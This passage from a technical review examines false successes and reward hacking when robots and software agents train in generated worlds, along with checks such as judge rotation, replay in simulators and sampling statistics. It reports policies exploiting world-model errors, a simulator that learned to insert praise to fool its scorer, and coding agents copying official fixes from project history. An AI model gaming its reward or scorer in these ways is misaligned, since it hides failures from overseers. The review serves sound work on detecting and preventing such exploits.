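Rotating the training judge is a different measure, meant to reduce the reward a policy gains from exploits. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh human feedback *k* times during a run. If α and β stayed the same and the distances were additive, the final gold score would be higher by β*d* log *k*. They didn't test this, and they expect the formula to fail when *k* is large. The calculation also depends on new feedback on the current policy's behaviour, which switching between existing judges doesn't provide.

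Yang and colleagues tested a form of rotation in which the training judge ignores a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each step. In the science run, the held-out score fell 21.5 points from its peak without rotation, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria ignored, and 16.4 points with 50% ignored. Stopping the original run near its peak of 67.5% would have helped more, since the score over the last 200 steps averaged 50.4% without rotation and at most 57.4% with it.

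Rotation also works poorly when the criteria overlap. If three of them reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are absent in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, so that the whole group is absent half the time. This improved the held-out score further. For robot judges, the equivalent would be rotating between model families and camera views.

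## How often must successes be checked against a real or simulated world?

Re-verification checks a sample of rewarded rollouts against a real robot, a classical simulator or a person, all of which are trusted more than the training judge. No published study appears to have compared checking schedules or measured how often a developer needs to check. Existing systems usually check against the real or simulated world once or twice in a training run, if at all.

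A complete check has four steps.

1. The developer draws a random sample of the rollouts that have earned a reward since the last check. For each one, the program must have saved the starting position, the actions, the generated video and the verdict.
2. A robot or classical simulator replays the actions, and a person, or a program that reads the objects' positions, decides whether the task succeeded. The fraction that fail is the estimated false share of the rewards.
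3. A person watches the generated video of each false success. If it shows a failure, the judge misread it and needs a better instruction, a stricter threshold or more training. If it shows a success, the world model was wrong, and the footage from the replay shows what it should have generated.
4. If the false share exceeds a limit set in advance, the developer pauses training, returns to an earlier checkpoint and repairs whichever model was at fault.

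### What each checker can see

A person who watches only the generated video can notice a melting bowl, an object that jumps, or an unfinished task that the judge passed, but a plausible fake will fool them as easily as it fools the judge. Human verdicts also can't correct footage that favours the wrong policy. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), people decided whether generated rollouts had succeeded, and the researchers compared the resulting success rates with real ones. One of the world models still made a weaker version of a robot policy look better than the fully trained version.

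No published study appears to report how often people miss false successes in generated video, or what each human check costs. The available spot checks measure the judge against human labels, which are assumed to be correct. In *VLAW*, people labelled 40 trajectories. The original judge had passed 23 of these, but 8 of the 23 (35%) were failures. With so few examples, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 57%, but even 16% was reason enough to make the judge stricter.

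Replaying an agent's actions outside the generated world tests whether the actions themselves accomplish the task. In an example from *EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to put a blue stapler on a scale. The generated video showed the stapler on the scale after 120 steps, and a vision-language model accepted this as a success. When a classical simulator executed the same actions, the gripper moved toward the scale but left the stapler on the table.

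They also had simulator outcomes for 700 generated rollouts on seven tasks. The vision-language model had accepted 197 of them, each by at least two votes out of three, and 63 of those 197 (32%) failed in the simulator. This is one of the few direct counts of false successes, and it comes from a world action model, which generates the video and the actions together, so the two can fail to match. The share of false successes may be different for a world model that receives the actions as input.

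Replays can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that some of their failures may come from the simulator's own physics. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which replays recordings of real robots in a simulator, found that a slight error in an object's starting position can change the moment of contact and turn a real success into a failure. Its program therefore makes up to eight attempts, shifting the objects by up to a centimetre in each direction and varying their rotation, and stops at the first success. Retrying helps avoid rejecting good rollouts, but it is too lenient for estimating false successes, because a movement that works only one time in five would pass within eight independent attempts 83% of the time.

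Executing saved actions shows whether a particular reward was deserved. Running the policy again is a different test, because the policy sees real frames and may correct a grasp that has started to go wrong, so the new run shows how well the policy works.

A classical simulator can check rewards only if someone has built one for the task and scene, and a developer who has one could often train in it directly. *World-VLA-Loop* reports that training in LIBERO itself, with true rewards, raised success to between 98% and 99% on three suites. Simulator checks make more sense when the simulator is too slow for training, or when researchers use it to stand in for a robot.

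### How many successes to check

Suppose that none of *n* randomly chosen rewarded rollouts turns out to be false. With 95% confidence, the true false share is then below about 3/*n*. To derive this rule, find the false share *s* that would produce such a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − *s*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *s* ≈ 3/*n*

| Rollouts checked | False successes found | Estimated share | Range at 95% confidence |
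|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | below 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | below 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | below 1% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| 500 | 25 | 5% | 3% to 7% |
| 100 | 31 | 31% | 22% to 41% |

Checking 100 successes is enough to distinguish a healthy run from one in which a third of the rewards are false. Detecting smaller changes takes far more checks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false rewards from 5% to 10%, a developer would need about 435 checks before the change and 435 after. If each robot attempt takes two minutes, including putting the objects back, each set takes more than 14 hours.

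These figures assume that the sampled rollouts are independent. Rollouts from the same GRPO group start from the same position and often make the same mistake, so 100 checks from a few groups give less information than 100 from many. A low average rate of false successes can also include one task with a high rate. If the 100 checks are split equally across ten tasks, each task gets ten, and even if all ten find no false successes, up to 26% of that task's successes could still be false.

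An unreliable replay makes the false share look too high. Suppose that 5% of the rewards are false, and that 5% of the true successes also fail on replay because of a slip or a misplaced object. The replay then fails for almost 10% of the sample. The developer can estimate this error by replaying real successes and counting how many fail the second time. If *r* is that fraction and *m* is the fraction of rewarded rollouts that fail, then

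false share = (*m* − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

This assumes that every false success fails on replay. In the example, it gives (0.0975 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 = 5%.

### Which successes to check

Most rollouts in a random sample are fine, so checking suspicious ones first finds more faults for the same effort. Good candidates are rollouts on which two judges disagree, those that a detector rates as risky, and those with unusually high rewards, because selecting for high reward also selects for rollouts that the judge overrates.

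*DreamTest* (2026) uses a world model in this way to find situations in which a trained agent fails at parking or driving. It generates an episode for each situation with the world model, ranks the situations by how likely the agent is to fail, and tests the top-ranked ones in a classical simulator. The ranking can be useful even when the generated episodes are inaccurate. In the driving task, generated episodes sometimes continued past the point where the real car had crashed, but their lengths still had a rank correlation of 0.82 with those of real episodes.

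The fault rate in a targeted sample must be reweighted to estimate the false share, the fraction of all accepted successes that are false. In the EVO-WAM test, the vision-language model accepted 197 rollouts. A second network inferred the actions from each video, and these matched the actions the system had generated in 107 rollouts and differed in 90. In the simulator, 15 of the 107 failed (14%), as did 48 of the 90 (53%). Weighting the two rates by group size gives a false share of 32%.

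Suppose a developer can afford only 60 replays, and takes 45 from the disputed rollouts and 15 from the others. This should find about 26 false successes, compared with 19 in a random sample. But 26 out of 60 is 43%, well above the true 32%, because the sample contains too many disputed rollouts. Weighting each group by its actual size removes the bias:

(90 ÷ 197) × 53% + (107 ÷ 197) × 14% = 32%

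The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 60 random replays. The developer still has to check some of the undisputed rollouts, because they include the false successes that both networks miss. In this test, those made up nearly a quarter of all false successes.

### Why an old check expires

A check measures the share of successes that are false for the policy that produced the sampled rollouts. As training changes the policy, that share can change a great deal, even if the world model and the judge stay the same.

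In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how text adventure games would respond to each command. They let several agents play in this world model, then replayed the agents' commands in the real game. Three of the agents, including GPT-5, succeeded every time in both. GPT-4o mini also succeeded every time in the world model, but only 69% of those successes carried over to the real game. The rate of false successes in the same world model therefore depended on the agent, from none for GPT-5 to 31% for GPT-4o mini. None of the agents had trained in the world model, so the difference arose without any of them learning to exploit its errors.

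Training can quickly increase the share of rewards that are false. If 3% are false at first and the odds of a reward being false double every ten updates, the share rises to 6% after ten updates, 11% after 20, 20% after 30 and 33% after 40. A developer who checked 100 rollouts only at the start would have a reassuring result that was badly out of date by update 40.

Spreading the same effort over the run works better as an alarm. The developer could replay 20 rewarded rollouts every ten updates and pause if three or more are false. If the false share is 3%, this rule would raise an unnecessary alarm in about 2% of checks. It would detect a false share of 11% in about 38% of checks and a false share of 20% in about 79%. Each sample is too small to estimate the false share well, so an alarm should lead to a larger check before anyone retrains a model. A sudden rise in imagined success, or growing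 disagreement with a held-out judge, is also a good reason to check early.

### WoVR's mid-training refresh

Jiang and colleagues designed WoVR to address the problem of a policy that changes as it trains. For each LIBERO suite, they collected 1,500 rollouts of the initial policy in the simulator, trained a world model on them, and then trained the policy inside that model. The policy's success rate in the generated world kept rising, while its success rate in LIBERO lagged behind.

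They then ran the improved policy in LIBERO, collected 1,000 more rollouts, retrained the world model on them, and continued training the policy. Afterward, the imagined success rate followed the real one more closely, because the world model had now been trained on the actual results of the kinds of movement the policy had learned to make.

To separate the effect of newer data from that of more data, they also trained a world model on 2,500 rollouts of the initial policy. The table shows real success rates (%) on two suites.

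| Rollouts used to train the world model | Starts near failures | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| 1,500 from the initial policy | yes | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| 2,500 from the initial policy | yes | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| 1,500 initial + 1,000 improved | no | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
| 1,500 initial + 1,000 improved | yes | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

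An extra 1,000 rollouts of the initial policy added only 1.7 points. Taking those 1,000 from the improved policy instead added another 5.0 points. If each suite's figure comes from the usual 500 test episodes, this difference is about 2.8 standard errors, so luck in testing is unlikely to explain it, though luck in training could account for some of it. Most of the total improvement came from the first world model, which raised average success by almost 26 points before any refresh.

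The fourth row shows the effect of the method's other main safeguard, which starts some imagined rollouts from recorded frames near a likely failure so that errors have less time to accumulate. Jiang and colleagues choose one starting point per task, based on when the initial policy usually starts having difficulty. The world model generates video from that point, using the first frame of the recording and the last four frames before the point. Removing these starts lowered average success by 2.8 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

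Across all four suites, the complete method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Ordinary GRPO, which used the same 2,500 LIBERO rollouts per suite directly for policy training, reached only 44.6%. Its rewards were all correct, but few. In this experiment, the rollouts improved the policy more when they were used to train a world model than when they supplied rewards directly.

WoVR also improved policies on two physical robot arms, with 90 test attempts on each. On a Franka arm, success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO, the earlier method by Zhu and colleagues. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. WoVR's lead over WMPO is about 2.4 standard errors on the Franka and 1.6 on the Piper.

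These robot results don't test the refresh, because Jiang and colleagues left it out to save time. Instead, they collected varied rollouts in advance by running several checkpoints saved during the policy's imitation training. They collected 120 rollouts per task on the Franka and 180 to 210 on the Piper.

The refresh also follows a fixed plan and doesn't depend on a check. Jiang and colleagues compare success rates and don't replay individual rewarded rollouts, so their results don't show how many rewards were false or whether the world model or the judge caused the errors. If the judge caused them, retraining the world model would help little.

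### Returning real outcomes to the models

*World-VLA-Loop* trains its world model on successes and near misses. The researchers collected about 50 of each per task, from policy rollouts and from a person steering the robot. Training on near misses forces the world model to learn what separates a grasp from a near grasp.

One test compared the outcomes in a world model's generated videos with the real outcomes of the same recorded actions. On two LIBERO tasks and one real task, the outcomes matched in 90% to 92% of cases. With a second world model, trained without near-success data, they matched in only 54% to 66%. The second model also had less training data overall, which may explain part of the drop, but the drop is so large that the missing near-success data probably explains most of it.

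The system predicts reward from the world model's internal features, using a small addition to that model instead of a separate judge. New rollouts therefore improve both the video and the reward predictions, but errors in the two are also likely to occur together because both depend on the same features.

After the first round of training on a real robot, the policy had learned an exploit. Its task was to push a cube into a dustpan, but it moved in front of the cube, a movement the world model didn't simulate correctly. The researchers added rollouts of this policy to the training data, retrained the world model, and trained a new policy from the original starting point. The new policy pushed the cube more precisely.

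Across the cube task and a cup task, successes rose from 12 of 60 attempts before training to 23 after the first round and 31 after the second. The second policy started from scratch, so its gain can't come from longer policy training. But the gain from 23 to 31 is only about 1.5 standard errors, and no control run used an equal amount of extra data from the old policy.

*VLAW* also runs two rounds on a real robot, with 50 real rollouts per task in each round. It retrains the world model in both rounds but the judge only in the first. To test the world model, the researchers used it to replay the actions from 50 recorded clips in which the robot had touched an object. A world model trained only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 real failures as successes. After training on the policy's own rollouts as well, it showed only 1 of them as a success, but it showed 4 of the 30 real successes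 as failures, up from 2.

The policy then learned by imitating successful rollouts, both real and imagined. Its average success on five tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. A policy trained on the same number of real rollouts but no imagined ones reached 75.2%. With 250 test attempts per policy, that 11.6-point difference is more than three standard errors. Imagined rollouts from the retrained world model were therefore useful, but the researchers didn't train a policy in the original world model, so we don't know how much of the gain came from retraining.

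A method can also do well without receiving any real outcomes during policy training. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) freezes both the world model and the network that scores progress before training the policy in imagination. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded state and continues for at most two action chunks. The scoring network estimates how much closer the robot has come to finishing the task, so the world model never has to generate the end of the task.

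Their policy sorted bricks from a moving conveyor in 85% of attempts, packed a backpack in 85% and closed a box in 95%, compared with 50%, 40% and 60% for a policy trained only on recorded data. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, but the combined improvement is far too large to be chance variation in testing. Short rollouts leave less room for errors to accumulate, and the scoring network had learned from real failures as well as successes.

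Real data still mattered, because the policy kept training on recordings while it learned from imagined rollouts. In an early version of the brick-sorting experiment, the success rate was 5% when recordings made up a tenth of the training data, 25% at three tenths, 50% at six tenths and 30% at nine tenths. The difference between six and nine tenths could be chance, but the drop at one tenth is clear. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy forgetting what it had learned from the recordings.

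Recordings keep the policy near behaviour that works, but they can't reveal a new exploit. With a frozen world model and no checks, a developer would discover the exploit only when testing the finished policy on the robot. The researchers acknowledge that their world model can still generate physically implausible events in rare situations.

### Checking compared with retraining

WoVR, World-VLA-Loop and VLAW experiment with retraining on new data. None of them replays rewarded imagined rollouts to remove false successes, so their results don't show how much checking contributes by itself.

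Zhou and colleagues come closest to isolating it. Their system generates videos and actions for new tasks, filters them, and trains on those that pass. They compared three filters, each with the same starting model and with 2,800 generated rollouts and 1,000 training updates each round. The starting model succeeded in 26.9% of attempts.

| Filter | Success after one round | Success after four rounds |
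|---|---|---|
| Vision-language judge alone | 37.9% | 43.7% |
| Judge and check of the inferred actions | 58.3% | 68.0% |
| Judge and replay in a classical simulator | 66.4% | 72.7% |

The simulator supplied only verdicts, and none of its footage was used for training. Its 29-point advantage over the judge alone therefore comes from choosing better rollouts. Checking the inferred actions achieved most of this gain without a simulator. The remaining 4.7-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce with 1,400 test attempts per policy. But success with the action check varied by 3 to 4 points between later rounds, so the simulator's exact advantage over the action check is uncertain.

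This experiment shows the value of checking every success that the judge accepts. That is practical in a simulator, but on a real robot it would cancel most of the savings from using a generated world. Spot checks remove far fewer errors. If the developer replays a random 5% of the rewarded rollouts and removes the false ones, about 95% of the false successes remain in the training data. Spot checks mainly help the developer decide when to stop training and which model to repair.

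A repaired world model doesn't guarantee a better policy either. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) used extra training to make a robot world model more sensitive to changes in the actions. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the model's recall rose from 53% to 70%, although the test rollouts had also been in the training data. Choosing among candidate actions with the model's value estimates produced no statistically established improvement in the robot's success.

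A direct comparison would give two training runs the same number of replays. One run would use them only to decide when to stop, and the other would also retrain the world model on the replayed footage. No published study appears to have made this comparison for reinforcement learning in generated video. The study would need to keep some replays out of retraining, because a world model will look more accurate on rollouts it has learned from than on the policy's next attempts.

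## What protects the reward when the generated world is a game or a computer screen?

Agents that play games or use computers also train in generated worlds, but researchers have published far less about their false successes than about those of robot arms. A false success looks different depending on how the world is generated. In some worlds, a video model draws each new frame, as in the robot studies. In others, a language model writes the text that a website or terminal would return, or it writes a program in advance and the program runs the world.

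### Worlds drawn by Genie 3

Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, generates a 3D scene from a text description or a first image and responds to keyboard and mouse input in real time. In *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the company trained an agent in such scenes. The agent is a version of its Gemini model that receives screen images and outputs key presses and mouse movements.

Another Gemini model supplies the reward. It scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, based partly on whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The team adjusted the model's prompt so that its scores matched human preferences on a small set of paired attempts. In the full method, Gemini also proposes the tasks and can focus on skills where the agent scores badly.

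The team trained the agent in urban scenes and tested it in natural ones, mostly on navigation tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store or walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The natural test scenes make it less likely that the agent had only learned the quirks of particular streets. But Genie 3 generated both sets of scenes, and the team doesn't report checking the scores against human ratings or another judge. If the agent had found a camera movement that makes Genie 3 draw the target object, it could have scored well in both.

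There is also no real candy store to replay the agent's actions in, so a reviewer can only look for inconsistencies, such as a lollipop appearing on a shelf that was empty a moment earlier.

An ordinary game provides firmer evidence. The team used the same judge in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on before. The agent at first scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds of training it did so on all of them. The judge used in training also gave these scores. However, when people guided an agent trained on Gemini's own tasks through the game, it progressed much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules determine when a shelter is built, so Gemini's rewards had taught the agent real skills. This is evidence that the judge works in ASKA, but it doesn't test the judge on footage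 from Genie 3.

The team's evaluations in ordinary games include stricter checks. For some tasks, the on-screen text that signals success must stay visible for several seconds. Where no program can detect success, five people rate each video. Requiring the signal to last in Genie 3 too could stop a brief glitch from earning a reward, but the team doesn't report trying this.

### Websites and tools simulated in text

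*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, which replaces the website with a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model receives the task, the session so far, the agent's latest action and a few similar steps from past sessions. It reasons about what the action would cause, then writes the next page as a short list of elements. It also writes the reward, which is 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise.

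Suppose an agent orders a shirt without choosing a size, and the real shop would refuse the order. DreamGym's simulator is designed to return a failure page and no reward. But if it writes an order confirmation instead, it will probably also give a reward of 1, because the same reasoning produces both. The agent then learns to skip the size. DreamGym has no separate judge to check the reward, and even a separate judge would be evaluating a page that confirms the order.

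The main experiments measure how well the trained agents do in the original environments and don't count such errors. The environments are WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebArena (copies of realistic websites). The table gives success rates with GRPO, averaged over three language models.

| Training | Real steps during training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
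| Original environment only | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

The figure of zero does not count the real recordings the simulator learned from. Training in DreamGym alone worked about as well as real training on WebShop and somewhat worse on ALFWorld. On WebArena it worked better than real training with all three models, and again when Chen, Zhao and colleagues replaced GRPO with PPO. But WebArena is slow and hard to reset, which handicaps real training. The agents also still failed at least 85% of its tasks.

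False rewards therefore didn't prevent useful learning, but these results can't show how common such rewards were. A short period of real training afterward added about eight points on both WebShop and ALFWorld. It may have corrected habits that the simulator had wrongly rewarded, or the agents may have benefited from more practice.

DreamGym's reasoning step and its examples from past sessions are meant to keep the simulator factual, and both helped. Without the reasoning step, the success rate fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. Without the examples, it fell to 59.2% and 9.7%, respectively. However, the examples start as real recordings and later include the simulator's own output, so an order it wrongly accepted could become an example for others.

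DreamGym's method of choosing tasks could also favour those that the simulator misjudges. To find tasks of medium difficulty, it runs each task several times and calculates the variance of the rewards, which peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts succeed. But an impossible task also scores 0.25 if the simulator wrongly marks half the attempts as successful, and DreamGym would then generate more tasks like it.

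### Does the simulator refuse what the real tool would refuse?

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this in *EnvSimBench*. They gave seven language models an environment's current state, a tool call and the tool's program code, and asked them to predict the tool's reply and any changes to the state. They got the correct answers by running the code. In the 20 cases where the tool returned an error, none of the models predicted a change to the state.

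With only 20 cases, a model's true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The models could also read the tool's rules in its code, which a simulator of a live website usually can't do. Liu and colleagues note that environments with implicit rules need separate tests.

All seven models were much less accurate when an action was valid and the state had to change. When one or two values changed, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave exactly the right reply in 80% of cases but the right new state in only 22%. With three to six changes, the figures were 76.5% and 8.5%. Some of these errors may be harmless, because the test requires an exact match even for values such as clock times, which a model may have no way to know. Others could corrupt the reward later. For example, the simulator might show the agent a correct confirmation but record the wrong order, and a judge that relies on that record would then give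 the wrong verdict.

Some simulators include explicit checks. The prompt in *EnvACE* (2026) tells the model to check each tool call against a list of allowed tools and their required formats, and to return an error if the call doesn't fit. This should stop malformed requests, but a correctly formatted request for a refund after the deadline would still pass.

*ParaAgent* (2026) trains its simulator on 241,949 real requests and responses, and reuses stored real responses. It deliberately adds errors such as network failures so that agents learn to handle them. But it also stores the simulator's own responses. If the simulator wrongly grants a refund once, the same request could return the same false answer every time, which would turn a random error into a systematic one.

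A simulator can also learn to exploit the language model that scores it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) imitates seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phone apps. A language model scored its predictions during training, and the simulator learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". An agent training in such a simulator could see reports of success that didn't depend on its actions.

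The Qwen Team responded by checking some predictions with program code, requiring exact matches where only one answer is correct, and hiding the simulator's reasoning from the judge. It reports that these measures worked and that training in the finished simulator improved agents more than training only in real environments. That result supports the simulator as a whole, but it doesn't show how many false rewards remain.

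*From Word to World* still gives the clearest count for text simulators. Its replays showed that up to 31% of an agent's successes were false.

### When the world is a program

In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an open language model, GLM-5.2, to build simulated personal computers with websites, files and software services. Their system, WildAWM, stores the results of an agent's actions in databases and files, so a program can test what the agent did. Its predecessor, *Agent World Model* (2026), also combined a database with a reward function for each task.

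In one task, the agent has to choose a speaker as a gift, add it to a shopping cart, record the choice in a file and message a friend. Three small programs check the file, the cart and the message. The agent can identify the right speaker only from its photo, so an agent that picks a plausible one from the text descriptions fails the cart check.

Some websites still displayed a success message without saving anything to the database. A judge looking at the screen might have passed these attempts, but the test program fails them. This prevents a false success but makes the task impossible. A test can also pass too easily, for example by accepting a list item that existed before the agent started.

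To find such faults, the researchers had various agents attempt each task six times, three of them with hints. They compared the test program's result with verdicts from a language model that read the extracted evidence and from an agent that inspected the computer before and after the attempt. A task had to pass five checks. To measure each check's value, they built training data without it, trained a small model to imitate the resulting demonstrations, and averaged the model's scores on four benchmarks.

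| Gate | Revisions per accepted task | Average score without this gate |
|---|---|---|
| All three verdicts agree on all six attempts | 1.09 | 22.6% |
| The test fails on an untouched computer | 0.05 | 24.1% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | 1.16 | 29.3% |
| At least one attempt without hints fails | 0.39 | 26.4% |
| The agent judge keeps its verdict when told that the opposite is true | 0.18 | 27.9% |

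With all five gates, the average was 31.9%, up from 22.3% before training. The last gate exists because language models tend to agree with what people tell them, and the agent judge's feedback can lead to changes in the test. Even after revisions, the gates rejected 47% of candidate tasks, leaving 341. At least half of the accepted tasks needed revision because the verdicts disagreed, so a model's first attempt at a test is often unreliable.

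The three verdicts can agree and still all be wrong, because GLM-5.2 wrote the tests and gave the other two verdicts. A check on 100 random rollouts partly addresses this. The tests agreed with the majority of three judge models in 95 cases, and with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 individually in 92 cases each. The researchers don't compare rollouts from early and late in reinforcement learning, so the check can't show whether agents learned to exploit the remaining faults.

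The reward leaves some room for this. If a task has *N* checks and *k* of them pass, a rollout that passes them all earns 1, and any other valid rollout earns 0.1 × *k*/*N*. A rollout that passes one of four checks earns only 0.025. But if the other three rollouts in its GRPO group earn nothing, its advantage is +1.73, the same as for a complete success. A single check that is too easy to pass could strongly affect training. The untouched-computer gate doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that the test as a whole fails.

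Results on other benchmarks are reassuring, though indirect. After imitation training, the larger of two models solved a net 93 more tasks on seven outside benchmarks than it had before. Reinforcement learning raised this gain to 129, while success on WildAWM's own held-out tasks changed little, from 37.3% to 36.0%. If the model had learned general tricks for passing weak tests, we would expect success to rise on the held-out tasks and change little on the outside benchmarks. Tricks that work only on the 208 training tasks would not show up in either result.

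A correct test can also reward the wrong behaviour if the agent can find the answer in its environment. *Maco-RL* (2026) found this where agents repair or write software. One agent retrieved the official fix from the project's saved history, and another copied the required code from a build folder. The finished code was right, but the same actions would fail in a project that didn't already contain the answer. The researchers removed the old versions and spare copies, and protected the test files so that agents couldn't change how they were scored.

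### Defences that still need testing

WildAWM's agreement gate is a kind of ensemble, but it operates only before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the test program alone supplies the reward, because running the agent judge on every rollout would take too many resources. The agent judge could serve as a held-out judge if it ran on a small sample of rollouts. No published study appears to have tracked such a judge through a training run in any of these worlds.

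Dual-noise verification, which replays the same actions with fresh randomness, could catch an order that a text simulator accepted only by chance. It would not help with stored responses or WildAWM's programs, which should return the same result each time. No published work seems to have tested this filter, or a penalty for disagreement between simulators, on agents that learn in text.

Re-verification would be easier to test because WebShop and ALFWorld exist as working programs. A developer could replay the actions from DreamGym's rewarded sessions in those programs and count how many sessions really succeed.
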